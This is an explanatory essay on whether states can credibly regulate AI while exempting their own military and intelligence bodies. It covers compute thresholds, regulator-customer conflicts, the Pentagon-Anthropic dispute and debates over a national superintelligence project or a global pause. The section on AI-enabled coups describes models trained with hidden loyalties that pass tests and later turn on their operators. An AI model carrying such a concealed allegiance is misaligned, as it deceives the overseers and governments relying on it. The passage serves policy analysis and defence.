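# Can governments credibly police AI development? National-security exemptions and the state as regulator, developer and inspector

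## What it means to police AI, and why security agencies are a special case

To police artificial intelligence (AI) is to set rules for how people build, test, release and use it, check whether they follow those rules, and penalise those who don't. A few governments have started to do this. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists South Korea's framework act and California's SB 53, a law on safety plans and incident reports, among other early examples. Governments are also heavy users of AI. Their militaries, intelligence agencies and defence research bodies (security bodies, for short) buy it, pay for its development and use it in secret, mostly outside the new laws. Whether a state in that position can police AI credibly depends partly on law and history, and partly on how developers make the technology.

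### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Its developers first gather and clean an immense collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths, and after billions or trillions of examples the network can handle material that was not in the collection. Engineers call these strengths weights, and a finished model is essentially a very long list of them.

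Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers. They then add filters, search tools and an interface, and put the system to use.

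Compute is the processing that AI development requires, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP of training as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a run of that size needs about 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is a little over 3,000 chips running at peak for a year, or 20,000 chips for two months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their peak rate. Regulators care about the number mainly because nobody can do a run this large with home equipment.

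How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on whether the developer releases its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then study the model, adapt it to a minority language or run it without sending private data to a third party. They can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

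### Where a government can step in

A government can intervene at the level of chips, training, testing, release or use. Chips attract the most attention, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters of AI chips draw enough power to be detectable. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them far more easily than anyone can withhold data or an algorithm. Processing power is easy to measure. And a few firms dominate the key steps of production. Partly for these reasons, the United States has used export licences to limit China's supply of advanced chips.

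At the training stage, a government can ask developers and data centre operators for information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists four kinds: notice before a frontier training run, details of physical and digital security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, imposed similar requirements. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and their test results. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force, reviewed eleven groups of existing US powers and concluded that together they could not support a full licensing regime without new legislation.

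Governments can also test AI models themselves. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), share responsibility for setting up classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Refusing release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model from spreading, but the legal tools for doing so are limited. LawAI explains that US export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for everyone.

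That leaves use, which most rules govern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Prohibitions on what a person does with a system were nearly four times as common there as prohibitions on what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

Compute is also becoming less useful for policing AI development. Developers now get more of their gains by letting a model process each question for longer, which adds nothing to a count of training FLOP. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called distillation, which spreads capabilities with little compute.

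### Rules, verification and enforcement

Intervening at any of these points takes rule-making, verification and enforcement. In restaurant hygiene, for example, the city council writes a code that tells cooks how cold to keep the meat, an inspector checks the temperature, and the city fines or closes kitchens that break the code. A council can do one of these without the others, but the result is usually poor, such as when an inspector finds violations and can only write reports about them.

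Much of AI governance is at that stage. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Verification is also harder for AI than for meat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that the large-scale computing a party declares is what the party says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in a known data centre or a hidden one. They hold that timely enforcement is impossible without verification, and note that a refusal to cooperate can itself count as evidence of a breach, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. They are wary of tools that both verify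 and enforce, and would have several parties approve any enforcement action.

### Four roles in one state

The state often buys, funds or develops the AI it polices, whereas a city does not usually own the restaurants it inspects or eat in them every night. As regulator, the state writes the rules, and as enforcer it punishes breaches. It is also a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon, the US defence department, hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million staff were using its AI portal (TechRadar, *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*). The state is also a funder or developer. In a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) describes the US government taking on part of the risk of building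 data centres, opening foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and acquiring shares in key suppliers. Each pairing of these roles creates its own conflict of interest.

A government that both regulates and buys AI has a conflict of interest, because a regulator sets limits and a customer would rather buy a product without them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days, which meant removing vendors' restrictions that went beyond the law. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the result "regulation by contract". Private deals set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government is the first and often the only party to interpret what is lawful at the moment of use. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's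 new power center* (2026) observed that its contract requirements can become de facto rules for the industry.

The conflict between enforcer and customer came into the open the following month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that his own department got six months. The designation has since been overturned, but the episode shows the Pentagon using its enforcement powers in a dispute over its own contract, and going easier on itself because it needed the product. It also illustrates how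 officials who both write and apply a rule can stretch it to fit a particular case. Axios reported that this designation is usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for a regulator that is also a funder or developer. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it, and during the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the old commission and created the NRC, which began work in January 1975. An NRC (2014) blog post credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight". The NRC is an interested party, but few dispute its verdict. The reform was limited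 in a way that matters here, because the NRC's work was with the civilian industry. The weapons programme went to the other successor agency, whose functions later passed to the Department of Energy.

The remaining two pairings involve ownership. An enforcer with shares in a company loses money when it punishes that company, and a customer with shares in a supplier has a reason to choose it over a better one. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) supports small public stakes in AI firms, but warns that a part-owner may hesitate to investigate a firm or challenge its market power, and that public contracts could keep an unviable firm in business. It proposes holding the stakes in a fund that has little or no voting power and is kept separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI.

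Most of these conflicts have not happened yet. The US government's large holdings so far are in suppliers such as the chipmaker Intel, in which it has invested $8.9 billion, according to a congressional research paper described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*. But a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 would make AI companies hand over half their shares, with voting rights and board seats. That is nearly the opposite of what Kalash recommends.

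### Three kinds of exemption

Lawmakers have mostly exempted security bodies, and these exemptions take three forms. In the first, the law excludes military, defence or national-security AI from its scope, as the EU's AI Act does, so an agency has no duties under it. The Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025) finds such exclusions in the most wide-ranging civil frameworks. In a statement to US senators during the Biden administration, the civil-liberties lawyer Patrick Toomey objected to a "two-tiered approach" that gave most agencies firm safeguards and national-security systems sweeping exemptions.

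Under another arrangement, the law applies but officials can waive it. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued federal agencies guidance of this type, which has since been replaced. It set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and let agencies opt out in some circumstances. The Brennan Center (2024) pointed out that agencies had to report each waiver to the budget office and generally disclose it to the public, but that no outside body reviewed the decision. The reporting requirement at least left a record of who had waived the rules.

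A law can also apply in full but be supervised in secret. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to seek approval for certain kinds of spying from a court that Congress created. The court meets behind closed doors and usually hears only the government's side. An outside body therefore checks the agencies, but the public has to take the quality of those checks largely on trust.

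None of the three is always the strictest. A rule that officials always waive protects nobody, and a closed court may be strict or may approve nearly everything. An agency exempt from an AI law is still subject to other laws. Tillipman notes that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the surveillance statutes bind the US government whatever its AI contracts contain.

### What would make a state's policing credible

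A state polices AI credibly if companies, citizens and other states have good grounds to expect the rules to hold even when the state would gain by breaking them. Whether they do depends on the answers to five questions, and a bad answer to one can matter less if the answer to another is good. For instance, a state that could never hide a breach would need much less trust.

1. Do the rules reach the state's own AI? If they stop at the door of the security bodies, a company's model may face tests that a military model with the same abilities does not.
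2. Does anyone else check the exempt agencies? Courts, legislatures, auditors and inspectors can do so under other laws, provided they have access to the secrets and some power to act.
3. Does the state use its power over companies by known rules? If not, a safety power can double as a bargaining tool, and companies cannot tell what conduct will bring a penalty.
4. Do states keep agreements that they could break in secret? Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, since restraint on one side could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.
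5. Could anyone find a breach? Large numbers of chips are detectable in principle, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cautions that some may sit among ordinary computers or inside sensitive military facilities, where a foreign inspector is least welcome.

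## The case for government policing with security work exempt

Many people who want governments to police AI also want them to leave their own security bodies outside the rules, and they see no contradiction in this. A police force carries weapons that it takes away from others. The argument has four premises:

1. Only a state has the powers that policing frontier AI requires. It can force companies to disclose what they are building, punish those that refuse, guard model weights against foreign spies and test models against classified knowledge.
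2. Publishing what a security agency's AI can do helps adversaries to evade it or copy it.
3. Defence belongs to elected governments and has its own law. Neither a company nor a civilian AI regulator should decide how an army fights.
4. A state that binds its own forces while its rivals do not will lose to them.

Civil AI law should therefore bind companies and ordinary agencies, while security bodies follow their own rules. The premise about state powers supports government policing, and the premises about secrecy, elected control and rivalry support the exemption.

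### Its advocates

The best-known advocate, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, went well beyond exemption. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the US government would have to take charge of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress. He expected it to resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than outright nationalisation. He wrote that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but that a sudden leap in capabilities would be more like fighting a war.

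For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and AI researchers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They propose securing the labs and slowing China down before pushing ahead.

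In a 2025 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Deborah Cheverton takes the exemptions as given but warns that they will not be enough. She calls them porous because militaries build on the same models as everyone else. Antitrust action against a big supplier could change what a military can buy. Courts could read civilian laws in ways that limit counterterrorism work at home. A spy could get into a government register of AI models and learn which ones defence tools run on. Noah Greene made a similar complaint in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024), noting that advanced military AI usually starts with commercial firms.

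Both are warnings about what could happen. Cheverton calls her tables of possible effects an initial assessment that is by no means comprehensive. Primer AI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored her report, though the council says donors do not determine its conclusions.

Defense Undersecretary Emil Michael put the case more bluntly during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In a television interview quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), he complained that his department depended on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

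### What became of the national project

The US government has so far adopted more of this plan's language than its structure. A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI in late 2024, and President Trump's order of November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission described it as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. But the order directed Energy Department laboratories to work on AI for science. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), by the commentator Philipp Dubach, scored Aschenbrenner's essays against events up to May 2026. It found that most of the technical forecasts had held up, but the political ones had fared worse: the labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and Washington had loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten. The score is provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028.

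Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun gradually, through public shareholdings, defence contracts, export controls and security vetoes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Ackerman supports nationalisation for quite different reasons, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the public to seize the companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer rejects government control altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

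Security strategists have become less sure of any single plan. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, now recommends keeping every option open. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 473* (2026) that RAND's strategy includes overhauling the security agencies, but also building regulatory expertise and tools to verify agreements with other countries.

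Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund. His November 2026 letter to investors still forecasts superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026). A hostile commentary, Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), reports that he sees a 10 percent chance of a total government shutdown of AI after a catastrophe. He also thinks regulation and a slower rollout would be good for AI investments, a judgement about share prices rather than about who should build the technology.

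### What only a state can do

The claim about state powers is strongest on coercion, since no company can subpoena a competitor or jail someone for leaking. Harris and Harris describe labs that direct government officials to their policy teams and forbid researchers to share concerns with the government, so what labs disclose voluntarily is probably filtered. Classified testing is also hard for private organizations to do. An examiner has to know the correct answer to judge a model's advice on a warhead, and in some cases only people with security clearances know it.

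Protecting the weights is less clear-cut. In a companion essay on security, Aschenbrenner reported an expert's estimate that even after an all-out private security effort, China would probably manage to steal the weights of human-level AI if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the odds below 10 percent. The expert is anonymous, and the estimate concerned systems that nobody had built. Some of the past espionage the essay lists succeeded against governments, including the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the penetration of an atomic weapons programme that kept its computers off the internet.

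Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but argues that nobody else can vet staff so intensively, threaten prison for leaks or fortify a data centre like a military base. That is a good argument for government help, but an agency can help a private lab without running it. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, some of them inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit its role to supervision, with close attention to security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

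Dubach finds another weakness in the comparison with the atomic bomb. States could control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium-235 and plutonium, but a thief can copy model weights without limit, and ideas about training spread through published papers. A well-guarded project could therefore keep all its files secure and still lose its lead. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

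None of this is a reason to exempt the state's own models from testing. The powers that let an agency examine a company's model would also let it examine another agency's model.

### Secrecy and supervision

One argument for the exemption is that disclosing details of military AI can help an enemy. An enemy that knows what a military model fails to recognise can disguise its vehicles accordingly, and one that knows which commercial model a targeting tool runs on can buy access to that model and practise against it. Harris and Harris replaced parts of their plan for slowing China with asterisks.

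These are reasons against publication but not against supervision, because an inspector with a clearance can read a test report that the public cannot. Harris and Harris are very worried about espionage, and they still ask for a good deal of supervision. They want checks in place well before a project needs them, including independent approval by several people for major decisions. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, and overseers who talk to the researchers directly instead of relying on the project's leaders. They look to the nuclear chain of command, which has to balance security, fast responses and democratic accountability.

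Advocates of a full exemption can reply that every inspector is one more person for a foreign service to bribe or blackmail, and that review takes time. Harris and Harris accept both drawbacks but argue that nobody can fix a concentration of power after the fact, and that visible oversight would help the United States win allies. The added risk also looks small, since a few dozen cleared inspectors would join a workforce that already includes hundreds of researchers, plus engineers and guards.

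A large project's existence may not be worth hiding. Everyone who discussed the matter with Harris and Harris agreed that a superintelligence project's energy use would reveal it. A government could announce the project and name its supervisors, and keep only its methods and results secret.

### Elected control

Aschenbrenner also argues for elected control by analogy with nuclear weapons, which democracies don't let chief executives own. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon of all. He contrasts the courts, laws and customs that have restrained the US government for centuries with the special governance of AI labs, which collapsed at its first test. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The EU treaties similarly leave national security to the member states. The laws of war already govern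 the battlefield.

Even critics of the White House accept part of this case. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* agrees that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models with national-security capabilities, but objects that the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model without a law that gave it the authority or a threshold for when to act.

That complaint exposes a gap in the argument, because the restraints on elected government that Aschenbrenner praises come largely from the legislature and the courts, not from the president or the defence department. A broad exemption, though defended as democratic control, weakens those restraints. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders he named in October 2026, has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Harris and Harris worry that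 a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

An advocate can answer that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. That difference is real, but the argument holds only if someone outside the agency sees the secret work on voters' behalf, because voters can't punish misuse they never hear about.

### Rivals

In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece that attacks his policy. Harris and Harris argue for the same view more carefully. They reject any agreement that depends on trust, because Russia broke a treaty on medium-range missiles for years and China will not discuss its nuclear build-up.

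The argument for an exemption is strong for weapons. If two air defences face each other and a rule makes one wait for human approval, the slower side may lose. But many rules impose no such handicap. Harris and Harris note that a cyberweapon or similar tool is useless if it behaves unpredictably, and Cheverton urges defence officials to adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools, partly to save money. A military probably gives up little by testing a system before using it.

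China's monitoring of its own citizens does not weaken the US Army, so the United States has no military need to match it. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, rivalry with China is therefore a much stronger argument for the Pentagon's position on autonomous weapons than for its position on domestic surveillance.

The advocates reply that foreign spies work inside the country. Harris and Harris regard insiders at the labs as a big problem, and Cheverton warns that limits on police AI could hold back tools for counterterrorism and covert monitoring that security agencies also need. This threat justifies watching particular suspects, and perhaps some searching of bulk data to find unknown ones. But the case for such a search depends on how many spies it would catch and how many innocent people it would expose. A court can weigh that, and the answer does not depend on whether Beijing has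 such a court.

Every state can make the same argument, including friendly ones. After the US government used export controls to force a shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) set out the case for other countries building their own frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by rivals, including attacks on data centres. Harris and Harris expect sabotage too, but think it just as likely if private companies do the work. They would reconsider cooperation if tamper-proof chips could show that each side was keeping its word, but they believe such chips are years away.

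### Exempting operations only

A weaker version of the view exempts security bodies' operational use of AI but keeps the development of general-purpose models under the ordinary rules. A company that trained a frontier model would have to notify the regulator, secure the weights and submit to tests, whether its first customer was a bank or an air force. If the air force then adapted the model to pick out tanks, the laws of war would apply instead of civil AI law. Cheverton similarly observes that the law of armed conflict covers military AI in operations, while civil law can still affect it elsewhere.

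This version keeps most of the original argument. A general model contains no battlefield secrets until an agency adds them, and a rival gains little from learning that the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. This version also addresses military technology that returns to civilian use. Aschenbrenner cites Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner, and he expects the companies in a national project to sell civilian products once the danger has passed. Under a full exemption, those products could be built on models that no civilian regulator had examined.

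The exemption should cover only uses that the law of armed conflict governs, because the word "operations" could include a wiretap as easily as an air strike. Surveillance at home would then stay under domestic law. Retraining a general model can also change its behaviour enough to make the original test results unreliable, so an agency that retrains one would have to test it again.

The hardest case is a model that a government trains from scratch in secret, because the general model is itself secret. A rule could apply to every training run above a certain size, whoever ran it, with security-cleared examiners in place of public ones. Defence officials would still have grounds to object. Cheverton warns that rules on general-purpose models can limit what militaries are able to buy even when military use is exempt, and a list of the largest models would attract spies even if few people could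 read it.

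## The case that state security bodies are the most dangerous AI actors

At a technology conference in Toronto in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that wherever countries were writing AI rules, "the regulations always have a little clause in them" that exempts military uses. He said the European legislation has one too. He blamed defence departments, which don't want governments to rule out lethal autonomous weapons. In the same conversation, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*, he asked governments to make the big companies test their models, because only governments are powerful enough to insist.

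Governments nearly always exempt their armies and intelligence agencies from AI rules, though some have used waivers instead. To anyone who thinks these bodies are more dangerous with AI than companies are, lawmakers have exempted the wrong party.

### Weapons, data and secrecy

A company can do a great deal of harm with AI, for instance by defrauding customers or losing control of a dangerous model, but an army or a secret police force already has weapons, prisons and the authority to use them. Governments carried out the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. AI mainly reduces the labour that repression takes. East Germany's Stasi employed about 90,000 people and ran nearly twice as many informants to watch a country of 16 million, and its officers still could not read everything they collected, as software can. Hinton called surveillance AI's most urgent danger because it will help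 authoritarian regimes stay in power.

Security agencies can also get data that companies can't. Google has a lot of data on its own users, but it has no right to tap a rival's cables or demand a bank's records. An agency that trains a model on classified files then has a plausible excuse for not showing the model to an examiner, because the model may repeat what was in them. Fortune (2026) describes the worry that secrets could reach the wrong people through AI training.

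The law also gives officials protections that company executives lack. Hinton doubted that the US Supreme Court was still much of a safeguard, partly because it was then considering whether prosecutors could charge a former president over official acts. Less than two weeks later, the court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The ruling doesn't cover the officers and analysts who carry out a president's orders, though a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

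Rivalry pushes both security agencies and companies to hurry, but agencies can hide their mistakes more easily. When a company's product fails, customers complain, journalists investigate and victims sue. In 1979, anthrax from a secret Soviet biological weapons plant killed dozens of people, and officials blamed tainted meat. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but the public didn't learn of it until the 1990s. Engineers elsewhere can't learn from failures that are kept secret.

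This argument rests on capacity and incentives, and it applies to some states much more than others. The Stasi would have been more dangerous with language models than the Norwegian army would be. The argument can also apply to companies. The East India Company had its own army, and it conquered and taxed much of India. The danger seems to come from having weapons and little outside scrutiny, and the organizations that have both are usually security bodies.

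### How AI could help a leader seize or keep power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most alarming version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought. They are concerned that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy using AI that is more capable than people at most tasks. Davidson also discussed the argument on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

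Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed the cooperation of many other people. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove the need for such cooperation.

If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader can fill those jobs with systems that obey only the leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. Each replacement can be justified separately, because it saves money or soldiers' lives, for example, and a later leader then inherits a force that will not refuse an order.

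Hidden loyalties are a different route, open to whoever builds the systems. A developer could train a model to serve the developer secretly while behaving normally in every test. Military robots running on the model would pass inspection, enter service and later turn on the government that bought them. A human conspirator has to recruit officers one at a time, any of whom may reveal the plot, whereas a hidden loyalty has to be added only once because every copy of the model has it. If AI systems also help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

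The remaining route is exclusive access. If a few officials or company managers alone controlled AI that was far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and breaking into computers, they could use it to gain power step by step until a coup was easy. An elected president might do this without soldiers in the streets. The president's staff could use the AI to find compromising material on opponents, draft legal pretexts and flood the country with propaganda before an election. If a court then ruled against the president, the officials who might have obeyed the court would already be gone.

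The three routes suit different people. A head of state already commands the armed forces and can lawfully order officials to adopt new systems, but usually has no role in training them. The head of an AI company controls the training but has no army. Either could end up with exclusive access. The report shows that the danger is greatest when the same people control both the models and the weapons, which is not quite the claim that security bodies are the most dangerous actors. That danger is an argument against a government-led superintelligence project like the one Aschenbrenner proposed, unless it has very strong oversight.

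In early 2026 the armed forces were some way from handing their work to AI. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that they used Anthropic's Claude more as a chatbot than as an independent agent. She said it ran in closely controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The leading models also need a cloud connection, which makes them unreliable for troops in the field and unusable for autonomous weapons, according to Defense One (2026). Engineers will probably overcome both limits, and startups are already building AI specifically for the military. But nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the evidence for the danger consists of a chain of plausible steps.

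Refusing to take part still works for now, in companies as well as armies. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, after its engineers revolted in 2018. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that AI companies may fear similar revolts. A government that trained its own models with its own security-cleared staff would face much less resistance.

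### Bind the state, or keep it out of the job

People who accept this diagnosis draw opposite conclusions from it. Davidson and his co-authors want to bind the state along with everyone else. They recommend that governments write down principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one model with a hidden loyalty cannot take over the whole force. They also want developers to audit models for such loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share powerful capabilities among several parties.

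An exemption hinders most of this, because an auditor who can't enter an agency can't look for hidden loyalties there. Companies have tried to fill the gap by contract. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's deal for the Pentagon's classified network reflected the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and its demand for human responsibility over the use of force. But a supplier has little way of checking what a customer does on a network that few of the supplier's employees may enter. The Pentagon has followed one of Forethought's recommendations, though for its own reasons. In March 2026 it was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) to replace Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*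 (2026).

Others conclude that governments should not be given the job of controlling AI, or at least not of halting frontier development worldwide. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that a temporary pause tends to become permanent, as Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power did after the Fukushima accident, and that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe enough to end one. Barnett adds that any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and that governments have failed to close tax havens even though the gains from running one are much smaller. The cost of training also keeps falling. He cites an estimate that human-level AI might eventually need only 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million when he wrote. Enforcers would therefore have to watch more and more people, and stop researchers from publishing ideas that would ordinarily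 count as free speech.

Barnett concludes, with some hesitation, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, though he doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting one. He also expects the damage to outlast the pause, citing the fact that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans decades after the communist state fell.

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the same debate, thinks that governments are unlikely to achieve a worldwide pause, and that a pause in one country would push research underground or into places with looser rules. Belrose argues that if governments did succeed, the institutions needed to enforce the pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. The economist Robin Hanson also finds pause rules risky, because the number of countries, firms and other organisations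 that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, and an enforcer would have to police more and more of them. Hanson also thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, which weakens the case for such policing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence to be lethal, has answered this objection because it proposes a treaty to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) admits that a government could abuse some of the powers it proposes, including central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is far worse. It argues that a private company, perhaps with government partners, will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if the system obeys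 its makers, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed the same concentration of power in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

Scher and colleagues add that the US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, which means much of the apparatus needed for enforcement already exists. That makes enforcement less novel, but security bodies run much of this apparatus, and Barnett worries about what they would do with more of it. The proposed safeguards are control by several countries, narrow legal powers and openness.

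MIRI's reply depends on somebody building a superintelligence that does as it's told, which MIRI doubts anybody can do. If MIRI is right about that, the few people in charge would lose control along with everyone else. The reply therefore works best against an optimist like Belrose, who thinks researchers are already aligning AI fairly well. An optimist can answer that several companies will reach each milestone at about the same time and keep one another in check, and Belrose fears that a pause would make progress more sudden when it ended, handing an advantage to a few. This part of the dispute is about how abruptly AI will improve, which nobody can settle by studying governments.

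The two camps disagree less about the growth of surveillance than they appear to. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a job that needs 81 chips today would need one in four years, and eventually an ordinary home computer could do it. They agree that monitoring home computers would be wrong, and they want to avoid the need for it by banning research that reduces the computing needed for training, which is the work Barnett wants to protect. Their plan relies on having to watch only thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, while Barnett's warning of a police state assumes that some of the research will escape the ban.

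The remaining disagreement is about how likely each disaster is. Some opponents of a pause put the chance of tyranny under a successful one at 30 to 40 percent and the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 or 2 percent. Those figures make a pause look like a terrible choice, but the comparison is incomplete unless it also counts the chance of tyranny without a pause. Scher and colleagues start from a 10 percent chance of extinction and consider even that intolerable. Neither side has much data. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that an objection to restraint must address the possibility of such a catastrophe rather than dismiss it. The tyranny objection can meet that requirement, because a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe too.

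This objection applies much more to a worldwide ban than to ordinary regulation. Barnett expects countries to regulate AI and thinks many such rules may be desirable. Enforcing a duty to test models before release requires an office and some examiners, but not monitoring of the world's chips.

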